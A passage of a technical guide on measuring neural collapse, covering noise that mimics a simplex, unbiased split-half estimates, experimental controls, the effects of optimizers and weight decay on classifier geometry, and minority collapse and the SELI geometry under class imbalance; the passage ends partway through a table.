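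The argument is right about average overlap, where random vectors are within 1.2% of the best possible value, but wrong about the largest overlap, which is more than three times as large for random vectors as for the numerical frame. It also fails on the measure its proponents prefer, each vector's largest absolute cosine averaged over all vectors. Random vectors score about 0.15 on that measure, and the numerical frame scores at most 0.066. Training could therefore reduce the worst interference considerably, but whether it does depends on the loss.

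### Noise that imitates a simplex

If the features carry no information about the classes, each class mean is a common vector plus noise from averaging m examples. The expected squared length of that noise, v, is the total variance of the features divided by m.

1. The noise vectors of different classes are independent, so their expected inner product is 0.
2. The average of all n noise vectors has an expected squared length of v/n. Its expected inner product with each noise vector is also v/n.
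3. Subtracting this average leaves each noise vector with an expected squared length of v - v/n, or v(n-1)/n.
4. The expected inner product between two of them becomes 0 - v/n - v/n + v/n, or -v/n.
5. Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives -1/(n-1), the cosine of a regular simplex.

In high dimensions the lengths hardly vary, so the expected cosine is almost exactly -1/(n-1). If the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction), individual cosines scatter around this value with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For ten classes in 512 dimensions, pure noise would give cosines of -0.111, give or take 0.044, and lengths that vary by only about 3%. The mean absolute deviation from the simplex would be about 0.035, a third of that in the three-class example of the previous section.

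*Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) proves a general version of this result. If the number of points stays fixed while the dimension grows, independent data points approach the corners of a regular simplex, and nearly all the remaining randomness is in how the simplex is rotated. In the paper's simulations with three points, the triangles were irregular in two dimensions, recognizably equilateral in 20 and close to equilateral in 200. The proof requires the coordinates to be only weakly dependent, so it doesn't apply if a few directions contain most of the variance. In that case, the expected cosine is still about -1/(n-1), but the scatter is larger.

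The spread within classes distinguishes this false simplex from neural collapse. Averaging m examples divides their variance by m, so the plain ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about m for pure noise. Under full collapse, it is 0. With equal class sizes, dividing the measured ratio by m gives roughly the share of the class means' squared length that comes from noise. This share is a negligible 0.1% for a ratio of 0.5 with 500 examples per class, but one half for a ratio of 5 with ten examples per class.

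Noise can also make unrelated networks look similar. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between networks, is in its simplest form the cosine between their two centered Gram matrices, treated as vectors. For two independent sets of noise vectors, each with ten classes in 512 dimensions, it would be about 0.98 because both sets are nearly simplices. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this false similarity increases with the ratio of dimensions to items. The paper corrects for it by repeatedly shuffling how items in one network are matched to items in the other, recomputing the similarity each time, and counting only the similarity that exceeds the shuffled values. After this correction, much of the previously reported convergence between large vision and language models disappeared, although agreement about which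 items are near neighbors remained.

### Partly noisy class means

Real class means usually combine signal and noise. Suppose the true centered means have squared length s and two of them have cosine c, while the centered noise has an expected squared length of t. The expected inner product is then sc - t/(n-1) and the expected squared length is s + t, so the measured cosine is approximately

(s/(s+t))·c + (t/(s+t))·(-1/(n-1)).

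This is a weighted average of the true cosine and the simplex value. Since t is proportional to 1/m, the simplex value has more weight when there are few examples per class. The table shows an example for one pair of classes out of ten. The pair's true cosine is 0.3, and signal and noise are equal at ten examples per class.

| Examples per class m | Share of noise | Measured cosine | Apparent deviation from -0.111 |
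|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.094 | 0.206 |
| 40 | 20% | 0.218 | 0.329 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.263 | 0.374 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.296 | 0.407 |
| No noise | 0% | 0.300 | 0.411 |

With ten examples per class, half of the deviation disappears. A researcher who measured the same network with more and more examples would see it move away from the simplex, although the network had not changed. Noise has the opposite effect on a network that has reached a simplex, because random scatter makes it appear to deviate.

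Unequal sample sizes also distort measured lengths. Suppose two class means have the same true length, and the noise in each example has ten times the squared length of the true mean. Noise then adds 1% to the squared length of a mean measured from 1,000 examples, but 100% if the mean is measured from ten, which makes it about 40% longer. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for an effect of class imbalance on training.

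The right class means for testing the training objective are those computed over the whole training set. These are exact, so they need no correction for noise. Noise matters when researchers use a subsample or test images, or when they want to draw conclusions about, for example, all possible photographs of dogs rather than only those in the training set.

### Inner products between separate halves

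The bias arises because an ordinary squared length multiplies the noise by itself, and because centering adds a little of each class's noise to every other class mean. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) removes the bias by multiplying together only estimates from independent parts of the data. For class means, the procedure is as follows.

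1. Split the examples of each class at random into halves A and B. Altered copies of one image must go into the same half, because their noise is not independent.
2. Compute and center the class means separately in each half.
3. For each pair of classes, take the inner product of one class's mean from A and the other's from B. Repeat with the halves exchanged and average the two results.
4. Estimate each squared length as the inner product of the class's mean from A and its mean from B.
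5. Divide the inner product by the square root of the product of the two squared lengths.

The noise in A is independent of the noise in B, so noise adds nothing to the expected inner products or squared lengths. In the ten-class example, the expected inner product is 0.3s and the expected squared length is s, so their ratio is again the cosine of 0.3.

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested the method on simulated recordings that contained only noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighboring conditions. Ordinary distances favored one of two competing models in about 77% of simulations, although neither model was right. Distances computed from products between independent parts of the data favored each model half the time, but they have a larger random error. The component of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise doubles with two parts and rises by only 25% with five, if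 every product between different parts is used.

Caplette and Lippé (2026) point out in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* that dividing by the estimated lengths can give extreme or even imaginary results, because the products in the denominator can be tiny or negative. In the ten-class example, about one in seven of the estimated squared lengths in 512 dimensions would be negative if the noise were ten times as strong as the signal. Forcing the results into the permitted range makes them look more consistent than they are.

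They propose a correlation distance that avoids these denominators. It is the average correlation between the two halves of the same condition minus the average correlation between different conditions. This distance is stable but still shrinks with noise, as they acknowledge. In the example with equal signal and noise, it would be about 0.23 instead of the true 0.7. That may be acceptable for ranking pairs by similarity, but not for comparing cosines with a fixed target such as -0.111. If the class means have similar lengths, it is better to divide every inner product by the average of the n estimated squared lengths, which is much less likely to be close to zero.

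### Errors in preparing the features

When a network's features are never negative, forgetting to subtract the overall mean inflates the cosines, as in the first section's example with 0.64. Even two unrelated vectors, with entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and negative values set to zero, have an expected cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32.

Subtracting the wrong mean can also distort the angles when classes differ in size. Suppose three class means form a perfect simplex, with cosines of -0.5, but 80% of the examples belong to class 1 and 10% to each of the others. Subtracting the average over all examples, instead of the average of the class means, changes the cosine between the two small classes to 0.32 and their cosines with class 1 to -0.81, which makes the two small classes appear to be merging. The mean of class 1 also becomes only a fifth as long as the other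 two.

Comparing one network's training features with another's test features is another source of error, because the result reflects differences between the datasets as well as between the networks. Test sets also tend to be smaller, which makes their class means noisier. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class but only 100 test images, so the noise in the test means would have five times the variance even if the features clustered equally tightly in both sets.

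Whether mislabeled examples change the measured angles depends on the pattern of errors. Suppose a network has learned a simplex of ten classes and places mislabeled images with their true class. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the measured class means shrink but the cosines between them stay at -0.111. If 5% of the cats are labeled "dog" and 5% of the dogs are labeled "cat", the cosine between those two classes rises to -0.006. Networks may instead memorize the wrong labels, and *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and Lienen, 2022) reports evidence that this weakens neural collapse. Repeating the measurement without the examples whose labels look wrong shows how much they affect the result.

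Batch normalization can distort the measured features if the network is left in training mode. In that mode, a batch normalization layer subtracts the current batch's average and divides by its standard deviation, while in evaluation mode it uses stored averages. If someone records features in training mode and loads the images one class at a time, the layer subtracts each class's own average, and the class means at that layer become identical. Mixed batches make the error smaller, but an image's features still depend on the other images in the batch. Running the network in training mode can also overwrite the stored averages, which makes later measurements wrong too.

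### Controls to report

- **Untrained network.** Measure the same network before training, with the same examples and code, to see how much of the arrangement comes from the inputs and the architecture. This control is especially important for feature dictionaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that dictionaries from randomly initialized language models often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained ones.
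- **Shuffled labels.** Keep the trained network's features, assign the labels to examples at random and recompute every statistic. If none of 999 shuffles gives a value as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000. Shuffling also accounts for the true shape of the noise. In a collapsed ten-class network, the features vary mainly in nine directions, so cosines between shuffled class means scatter by about 0.33 instead of 0.044. For a maximum, such as the closest pair or the best layer, take the same maximum in every shuffle. Training a new network on shuffled labels is a separate experiment, which tests whether similarities between the real classes caused the gap.
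- **Random vectors.** Use the same n and d, and apply the same centering and normalization. For a dictionary, also train a version whose directions stay fixed at random values. When Korznikov and colleagues restricted parts of their dictionaries to random values, interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also noticed that learned directions tend to stay near their random starting points. A dictionary may therefore match the random baseline because training barely moved it, regardless of how the network arranges its features.
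- **Several seeds.** Repeat training from different random starting weights and report the spread of the results. More runs may be necessary than intuition suggests. In a random order around a square, cats have a two in three chance of being next to dogs, so the five out of five runs that Jiang and colleagues observed would happen by luck 13% of the time. Eight runs out of eight would reduce that probability to 4%.
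- **Numerically optimized frame.** Search for the best arrangement with the same n and d, starting from random vectors and also from the learned ones. Report its coherence along with the Welch bound and any better known construction. For 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, a learned coherence of 0.15 would be more than four times the Welch bound, but also well below the 0.22 of random vectors and about 2.4 times the best known value.

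## Deviations left by unfinished training and by the optimizer

If a gap is too large to come from chance or measurement error, the network may still have been approaching the optimum when training stopped, or it may have settled in another arrangement. Telling these cases apart requires more than one checkpoint. Rupa trained networks with five hidden layers on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell below 0.05 on both. On FashionMNIST it kept falling, reaching 0.012 at the last measurement, while on CIFAR-10 it levelled off.

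### Groups by meaning before the simplex

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis tracked how representations approached the simplex in three artificial languages, where they knew exactly what any two inputs had in common. In the simplest language, every input consists of a unique ID number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of circle, square, triangle or star. The model predicts one of n = 8 labels, each combining a color and a shape. For example, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are 800 examples, 100 for each label. Nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

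At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the correlation between the Gram matrix of the last-layer features and each of two reference matrices, which have an entry for every pair of examples. In the semantic matrix, the entry is the number of attributes the two examples share: 2 if they have the same label, 1 if only the color or only the shape matches, and 0 otherwise. In the simplex matrix, the entry is 1 if the two examples have the same label and 0 otherwise.

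The models were transformers with one to eight layers and 4 to 64 dimensions, trained for 10,000 epochs. By epoch 30, the features had grouped by color and shape, and in some models the correlation with the semantic matrix came close to 1. That correlation then declined, while the correlation with the simplex matrix rose throughout training.

If the centered class means matched the semantic matrix exactly, the cosine between two of them would be 0.2 when their labels share an attribute and -0.6 when they share none. In a simplex of eight vectors, every cosine is -0.143, so the mean absolute deviation from the simplex would be 0.39. A researcher could work out from the pattern of these deviations which labels share an attribute. Deviations early in training can therefore contain information about the data that is lost once the simplex has formed.

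The two reference matrices have a correlation of 0.71 because both have their highest values for examples with the same label. Even a perfect simplex would therefore seem to have a good deal of semantic structure. A second comparison avoided this problem by using only pairs with different labels, and the semantic correlation again rose early and fell later.

Larger models matched the semantic matrix more closely at first and the simplex more closely at the end, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the early grouping. But the smallest models, with four or six dimensions, could not have reached the simplex, because eight vectors need seven dimensions to form one.

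Sentences in the second language follow a template in which the categories of the subject and verb together determine the category of the object. The language has 10,000 examples and 100 combinations of categories, and some verb categories are much more common than others. The features again grouped by meaning early on and later lost most of this grouping. Some similarities between different labels remained after 10,000 epochs. The unequal frequencies may explain them, since the optimum for such data is the SELI geometry rather than a simplex.

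In the third language, each token's position in a grammatical tree determines which earlier token sets the answer's category. With 2,000 examples and 16 labels, the semantic grouping peaked later than in the first language and was still faintly visible at the end of training. Models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider ones. A simplex of 16 vectors needs 15 dimensions, so only the 8-dimensional models had too few to form one. The researchers suggest that a hierarchical task may be harder to learn and may weakly favor the simpler semantic arrangement.

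Measuring an earlier layer could make a network seem undertrained even after training has finished. In all three languages, the simplex pattern was generally strongest near the output, and in the first language, semantic groups could persist in earlier layers after they had faded in the last one.

### Why shared meaning comes first

To explain the order of events, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis analyzed a much simpler model. It has one vector for each token, sums the vectors of the input tokens, and rescales the sum to length 1. Its classifier vectors form a fixed simplex.

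In the first step of gradient descent, each example pulls the vectors of its tokens toward the classifier vector of its label. An ID occurs in only one example, so its vector receives one pull. The vector for "red" receives a pull from every red example, including red squares and red stars. With m examples per label, the features of a label with classifier vector w therefore change by approximately a constant times

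w + m·(sum of the classifier vectors with the same color) + m·(sum of those with the same shape).

One simulation used five examples per label (m = 5). For this value, this formula gives changes with a cosine of 0.40 between labels of the same color, -0.10 between labels of the same shape and -0.70 between labels that share neither. Color has more influence because four labels share each color but only two share each shape. The model thus groups inputs by meaning from the first step, but only because they contain the same tokens.

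The color and shape vectors cannot form the simplex alone, because after centering, their sums span only four dimensions and the simplex needs seven. The ID vectors have to supply the rest, which takes much longer because each of them receives so few pulls. The researchers proved that if gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss in this model, the features form a simplex. When they trained the classifier vectors as well, the transition came later but was otherwise similar.

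This result depends on rescaling the features to length 1. Without that step, the model converges to an arrangement that keeps the semantic groups. The same data can therefore produce a gap that is temporary in one architecture and permanent in another, so a gap that matches class similarity doesn't prove that training is unfinished.

These experiments repeated the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Real text also contains short contexts that recur with different next words, which can be another cause of similar contexts being placed together. The semantic groups in large language models resemble the early phase of these experiments, but the researchers leave open whether the two have the same cause.

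### The time between fitting the data and collapsing

The geometry of a network's representations can keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved for a simplified class of deep networks that fitting the training set and shrinking the spread within classes happen on separate time scales. The shrinking can lag far behind the fitting, depending on the strength of weight decay. They use this lag to explain grokking, in which accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training data.

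Rupa found that the feature norm, the average length of the uncentered feature vectors, is a measurable sign of when collapse sets in. She trained networks for 200 epochs with cross-entropy, then switched to squared error, and recorded the feature norm at the first epoch when the variance ratio fell below a threshold. For a given architecture and dataset, this norm varied by less than 8% between runs.

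| Dataset | Five hidden layers | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

The threshold was 0.01, except for the five-layer networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where it was 0.05. Width and weight decay affected when collapse happened but hardly changed the norm at which it happened. The same was true of depth when Rupa kept the threshold fixed. The activation function did change the norm.

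To test whether the feature norm causes collapse, Rupa rescaled the last hidden layer's weights before the switch to squared error. The norm then started at about 5, 16 or 49, but always returned to about 1.1 by the time of collapse. Collapse came after roughly 290 to 320 epochs in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The norm therefore seems to result from the same process that tightens the classes. It also wasn't useful as an early warning, because it reached its final range only shortly before the variance ratio did.

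A short calculation gives the right order of magnitude for the norm. Suppose the class means have length a, the classifier vectors have length b, and both form the same simplex. For n classes, the squared-error targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and under a weak penalty the best fit is ab = (n-1)/n. With the same penalty on both sets, a and b are equal, so each is √0.9, or about 0.95, for ten classes. Because the loss determines only the product ab, an architecture that makes long features easier to produce could have a much larger norm. The calculation cannot predict the norm of 5.87 for ResNet-20, so the norm has to be measured for each combination of architecture and dataset.

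The norm also depends on the loss. In a five-layer network trained on MNIST with cross-entropy alone, the norm stayed between 11 and 25 for 600 epochs. The variance ratio never fell below 0.076, although the network had fitted at least 99% of the training data by epoch 20. Cross-entropy has no target score at which longer vectors stop reducing the loss, so a norm of about 1 is not a suitable benchmark for a network trained with cross-entropy alone.

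### The sum of the classifier vectors

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues studied whether the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects the final geometry. Their metric NC0 measures a common shift in the classifier vectors. Up to a constant factor, it is the length of the sum of all n vectors, which is the row sum of the classifier matrix.

NC0 must vanish if collapse is complete, because the centered class means sum to zero and the classifier vectors are then scaled copies of them. Strictly, the sum of the classifier vectors only has to vanish relative to the size of the classifier matrix. The researchers checked NC0 divided by that size and found almost the same trends, except in runs without weight decay. A zero sum does not prove collapse, however, since the corners of a square centered at the origin also sum to zero.

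NC0 is easier to analyze than the other measures because the cross-entropy loss has no direct effect on it under stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For an example with feature vector h, the gradient for class k's classifier vector is h multiplied by the predicted probability of class k, minus h if k is the correct class. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for all the classifier vectors add up to zero, and only weight decay can change the sum of the classifier vectors.

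If weight decay shrinks the weights directly, each step multiplies the sum by 1 - ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so the sum decays exponentially. Without weight decay, the sum keeps its initial value however long training continues.

### Coupled and decoupled weight decay

Coupled weight decay adds λ times each weight to that weight's gradient before the optimizer processes the gradient. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weight separately, without changing the gradient. The two are equivalent for SGD without momentum (a running average of past gradients). They differ for Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay.

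The difference is easiest to see in SignGD, an extreme case of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose a weight is 2, λ is 0.0005 and the gradient of the loss is -0.0005. With coupled decay, SignGD takes the sign of -0.0005 + 0.001, which is positive, so the weight falls by a full step. With decoupled decay, SignGD takes the sign of the gradient alone, which is -1, and then adds the decay term of 0.001, so the weight rises by almost a full step. If the gradient stayed negative, the weight would keep growing until it reached 2,000.

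Taking signs also destroys the cancellation that keeps the loss from affecting NC0. The gradients -0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 sum to zero, but their signs sum to 1. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues worked out the consequences for features that already form a simplex. With decoupled decay, the squared length of the summed classifier vectors grows toward a value proportional to (n-2)²/λ², which is zero only for two classes. With coupled decay, the sum grows at first, but the decay term eventually reverses the sign of some updates, and with a suitable schedule of falling learning rates the sum returns to zero. (The paper's overview table has these two results the wrong way round, but its theorems and proofs are clear.)

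In the decoupled case, the classifier vectors deviate from a simplex only by a common shift. For ten classes, their pairwise cosines are all 0.6 instead of the simplex value of -0.111, but subtracting their mean turns them into a perfect simplex. Like any common shift, this one doesn't change the network's predictions.

### Final geometry under different optimizers

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues did about 3,900 training runs, nearly all of them with two convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used six optimizers and varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. About 2,500 runs reached 99% training accuracy. The table gives the final values for a residual network on FashionMNIST in a set-up that follows the 2020 study of neural collapse. Signum is SignGD with momentum, and a W at the end of an optimizer's name means decoupled weight decay.

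| Optimizer | Spread within classes (NC1) | Distance from simplex (NC2) | Mismatch of classifier and class means (NC3) | NC0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| SGDW | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 5.33 |
| Signum | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SignumW | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 3,186 |

SGD and Adam came closest to neural collapse. SignumW ended farther from the simplex than it started. Its mismatch of 1.40 is almost √2, the distance between two normalized matrices that are orthogonal to each other.

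SGDW and AdamW look similar on the first three measures, but their gaps have different causes. Under SGDW, NC0 fell by 68.9% from its initial value. The exponential rule predicts a 69% fall over 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.0679 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the settings the run probably used. The remaining sum is therefore what one would expect from unfinished decay. Under AdamW, NC0 rose during training, so continuing the same training probably would not remove it.

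Other runs support this distinction. With a hundred times that weight decay, SGDW reached an NC0 of 0.00015, a distance from the simplex of 0.15 and a mismatch of 0.10, so decoupling alone doesn't prevent collapse under SGD. The AdamW run with the lowest mismatch was about as close to the simplex, at 0.14, but its mismatch was still 0.49 and its NC0 was 8.09. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. Since they measured the mismatch with uncentered classifier vectors, a shift common to all the vectors could account for some or all of it. In the SignGD example with ten classes, the shift alone would give a mismatch of 0.89.

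Longer training did not remove the difference between Adam and AdamW. After 2,000 epochs instead of 200, within-class spread and distance from the simplex had improved in some AdamW runs, but NC0 and the mismatch had barely changed. The researchers also combined coupled and decoupled weight decay in one optimizer, keeping the total at 0.0005. As they shifted more of the total from decoupled to coupled decay, NC0, the distance from the simplex and the mismatch all improved smoothly, and accuracy on new images changed little.

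AdamW's result is therefore not simply a failure to reach the optimum, because the simplex may be the wrong benchmark for its classifier vectors. The proofs that favor the simplex concern the sum of a loss and a penalty on squared weights. Coupled decay adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient, so training settles only where the gradient of the sum is zero. An adaptive optimizer with decoupled decay, such as AdamW, can settle where that gradient is not zero.

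The evidence is weaker for transformers. In preliminary experiments with small vision transformers, NC0 first rose and then fell as weight decay increased, under both Adam and AdamW. Rupa trained a small vision transformer with AdamW and squared error, and the cosines between its class means ended only about 0.05 from the simplex value on average. AdamW therefore doesn't prevent class means from approaching a simplex, though it may still affect the classifier vectors.

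### Equal training loss with different geometry

Two networks can fit the training data equally well and still have different arrangements. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues trained the same network using SGD with momentum 0.7 and 0.9, keeping the other settings fixed. The two runs ended with almost identical training loss but considerably different collapse measures. Momentum makes coupled weight decay act faster on the sum of the classifier vectors, by a factor of about 1/(1-β) for momentum β, which is 3.3 at 0.7 and 10 at 0.9. Whether two runs are equally good solutions depends on the loss plus the weight-decay penalty, since the loss alone leaves out the size of the weights.

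The optimizer can also change which patterns a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, an optimizer that makes the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update approximately 1. Gradient descent learns strong patterns first, whereas Muon learns strong and weak ones at the same speed. They trained a linear network to translate four numbers between seven input formats and seven output formats, but showed it only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. Under SGD, the layer shared by all formats ended with a rank of about 4, which matches the task, and the network handled the unseen combinations. Under simplified Muon, the effective rank was much higher and the network memorized each training combination separately.

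*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between the features that Muon, Adam and SGD produce with the same architectures and training budgets, though its assessment of Muon is more favorable. These results suggest that the early grouping by meaning may also depend on the optimizer, but neither Muon study tested this. In the color and shape model, this grouping arises because shared tokens receive larger updates than IDs, and Muon evens out such differences.

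### Measures that level off above zero

Because the collapse measures level off above zero and have no common scale, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues compared each value with the value before training and the lowest value in any of their runs. The lowest values were around 0.1 for the distance from the simplex and for the mismatch, but about ten times smaller for the spread within classes. The best AdamW run reduced the mismatch from 1.40 to 0.49, about 70% of the way to the lowest value of 0.10. They argue that other researchers had mistaken values of about 0.5 under AdamW for collapse.

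A curve can also level off because the learning rate has fallen. In the SGDW run, the learning rate dropped by a factor of 10 after one third of training and again after two thirds. Under the exponential rule, NC0 falls by only 1% over the last 67 epochs at the final rate, which would look flat on a plot. To reach 1% of its initial value, NC0 would need about 215 more epochs at the original learning rate, but more than 21,000 at the final one.

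### A procedure for finding the cause

1. **Follow the measures over checkpoints.** Begin when training accuracy levels off, and record the spread within classes, the lengths and cosines of the class means, the alignment with the classifier vectors, NC0 and the feature norm. Measure the classifier vectors with and without centering. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, show how to keep the cost low: they compute the variance ratio after every epoch on 5% of the training data, with the classes in their original proportions. Such a subset is enough to show a trend, but the final cosines should come from the full training set, since noisy class means can imitate a simplex.

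2. **Extend training.** Continue for several times the original number of epochs. Start one continuation from the final checkpoint and another from a checkpoint before the first drop in the learning rate. If the gap closes only in the second, the learning rate had frozen the network before it finished. If it stays the same in both, the network has probably settled.

3. **Vary weight decay.** Try zero and at least three other strengths, and compare coupled with decoupled decay. Without weight decay, 2,000 epochs of SGD left Zhao, Cheng and colleagues' network at a distance of about 0.55 from the simplex, whereas 200 epochs with a well-chosen decay brought it to about 0.2. If stronger decay closes the gap sooner, training was probably unfinished. Too much decay has the opposite effect. In Rupa's five-layer networks on MNIST, collapse took 380 epochs at a decay of 0.00001 and 290 at 0.00005,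 but at 0.0005 the variance ratio stalled near 0.03 in every run. Strong decay can also make a low-rank arrangement the true optimum. If the gap depends mainly on whether the decay is coupled, the optimizer is the likely cause.

4. **Compare the residual with class similarity.** Choose a table of similarities before looking at the network, such as the number of attributes two classes share. Subtract -1/(n-1) from each cosine between different classes and correlate the results with the table. To test for chance, shuffle the class names in the table and recalculate the correlation many times. Report the size of the effect as well, because correlation ignores it. In the color and shape language, cosines of -0.10 for labels that share an attribute and -0.20 for the others would still correlate perfectly with the number of shared attributes, although the difference between the two groups would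 have shrunk from 0.8 to 0.1. If this difference keeps shrinking as training continues, the network is probably still leaving its semantic phase. If it stays constant at a high learning rate, the similarity is part of the arrangement in which the network has settled, and the cause may be the architecture, a low-rank optimum or the training data.

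## Deviations caused by imbalanced or biased training data

When classes differ in size, the simplex is usually no longer optimal, so a fully trained network can be far from one. Large differences in class size are common. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) mentions a dataset of scene photographs whose large classes have about eight times as many images as its small ones, and a labeled text dataset where the ratio can exceed one hundred.

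A small example shows why imbalance moves the optimum. Suppose two large classes have ten examples each and two small classes have one each. In the unconstrained features model, weight decay penalizes the squared lengths of 22 feature vectors, 20 of which belong to the large classes, but of only four classifier vectors. Shortening a large class's ten features and lengthening its one classifier vector can therefore reduce the penalty without changing the scores. Suppose every example has to score exactly 1 more for its own class than for any other. Half the total squared length is then at least 7.04 for a simplex, even with the best relative scale of features and classifier vectors, which is 8% more than the 6.51 that the best arrangement needs for the same scores.

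### Minority collapse

Fang and colleagues studied classes of unequal size in 2021 with the layer-peeled model. Like the unconstrained features model, it treats the features as free variables, but it limits vector lengths instead of penalizing them. The average squared length of the classifier vectors must stay below one constant, and that of the features below another. The model averages the features' squared lengths first within each class and then across classes, so a class of five examples counts as much toward the limit as a class of 5,000. The loss still counts every example equally.

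For balanced classes, every minimizer of this model is a simplex. Unequal classes have no simple formula for the minimizer, but Fang and colleagues converted the model into a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. They solved it for ten classes of two sizes and increased the imbalance ratio R, the size of a large class divided by the size of a small one. As R grew, the angles between the small classes' classifier vectors shrank, reaching zero at a finite threshold. Beyond the threshold, all the small classes share one classifier vector, an effect named minority collapse. The threshold is lower when the length limits are tighter or fewer classes are small. Fang and colleagues proved only that the vectors merge as R goes to infinity, so the evidence for a finite threshold is numerical.

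The small classes merge because they hardly affect the average loss. With seven classes of 5,000 examples each and three classes of five examples each, the small classes supply 15 of 35,015 examples. If the network stops distinguishing them and gives each a probability of one third, the average loss rises by log 3 times 15/35,015, or about 0.0005. Keeping three separate directions would use up length that reduces the loss more elsewhere.

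Once the small classes' classifier vectors merge, a network without bias terms gives those classes equal scores for every input, so it cannot classify even their training examples correctly. Minority collapse therefore rules out zero training error, although the overall error rate can be tiny.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. Three, five or seven of the ten classes kept all their images, and each of the others kept a fraction 1/R. Once R was large enough, the small classes' classifier vectors collapsed onto one direction (average cosine 1). For a ResNet18 with seven large classes, this happened at R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST and R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which left each small class with two images and one image respectively. For a VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the threshold in the layer-peeled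 model closely matched the measured one at two strengths of weight decay, and the stronger decay caused collapse at a lower R. The match is slightly less impressive than it looks because the researchers took the model's two length limits from the trained networks.

In another experiment, the small classes stayed at five or six training images each while the large classes became a thousand times as big. Accuracy on test images from the small classes fell, even though those classes had as much training data as before. A ResNet18 trained on FashionMNIST with seven large classes classified only 5.5% of the small classes' test images correctly.

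### The SELI geometry

A year later, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, derived the whole arrangement for networks that do fit every training example. They called it simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI. Their theorem assumes two class sizes, at least n-1 dimensions, and a weight-decay penalty that approaches zero. The prediction needs only the labels:

1. Write the labels as a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each example. The entry is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 otherwise.
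2. Center the matrix by subtracting 1/n from every entry, so that each column sums to zero. With four classes, the entries become 0.75 and -0.25.
3. Take the singular value decomposition, which writes the centered matrix as VΛUᵀ. The columns of V are contrasts between classes, the columns of U are the matching patterns over examples, and Λ holds the singular values.
4. The Gram matrix of the classifier vectors is VΛVᵀ.
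5. The Gram matrix of the features is UΛUᵀ. All examples of a class have the same feature vector, so keeping one row and one column for each class gives the Gram matrix of the class means.

When the penalty is close to zero, training finds the shortest vectors that give every example a margin of at least 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that every margin is exactly 1 at the optimum, whatever the imbalance ratio, which makes the table of scores equal to the centered label matrix. The classifier vectors and features are the two factors of this matrix. As with weight decay on any product of two matrices, the split with the shortest vectors gives each factor the square root of every singular value, and the minimum of the objective is the sum of the singular values.

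If the classes are balanced, all n-1 singular values are equal and both Gram matrices are those of a simplex. With two classes, there is only one contrast, so the two vectors are opposite at any imbalance ratio.

### Four classes at a ratio of ten to one

For the two classes of ten examples and two classes of one, the centered label matrix has 4 rows and 22 columns. The contrast between the two large classes, (1, -1, 0, 0)/√2, assigns 1/√2 or -1/√2 to each of their 20 examples and 0 to the other two. The squares of these values sum to 10, so the singular value is √10. The same calculation gives the other singular values.

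| Contrast between classes | Singular value σ |
|---|---|
| One large class against the other | √10 = 3.16 |
| Both large classes against both small ones | √5.5 = 2.35 |
| One small class against the other | 1 |

Along each contrast, the classifier vectors' coordinates are those in V multiplied by √σ, and the class means' coordinates are those in V divided by √σ. For example, the squared length of a large class's classifier vector is 3.16/2 + 2.35/4, or 2.17, and that of its class mean is 1/(2·3.16) + 1/(4·2.35), or 0.26. The table gives all the lengths and cosines. The simplex column is for four balanced classes with one example each. The scale of each set is arbitrary, so only the ratios between lengths within a column matter.

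| | Simplex | SELI classifier vectors | SELI class means |
|---|---|---|---|
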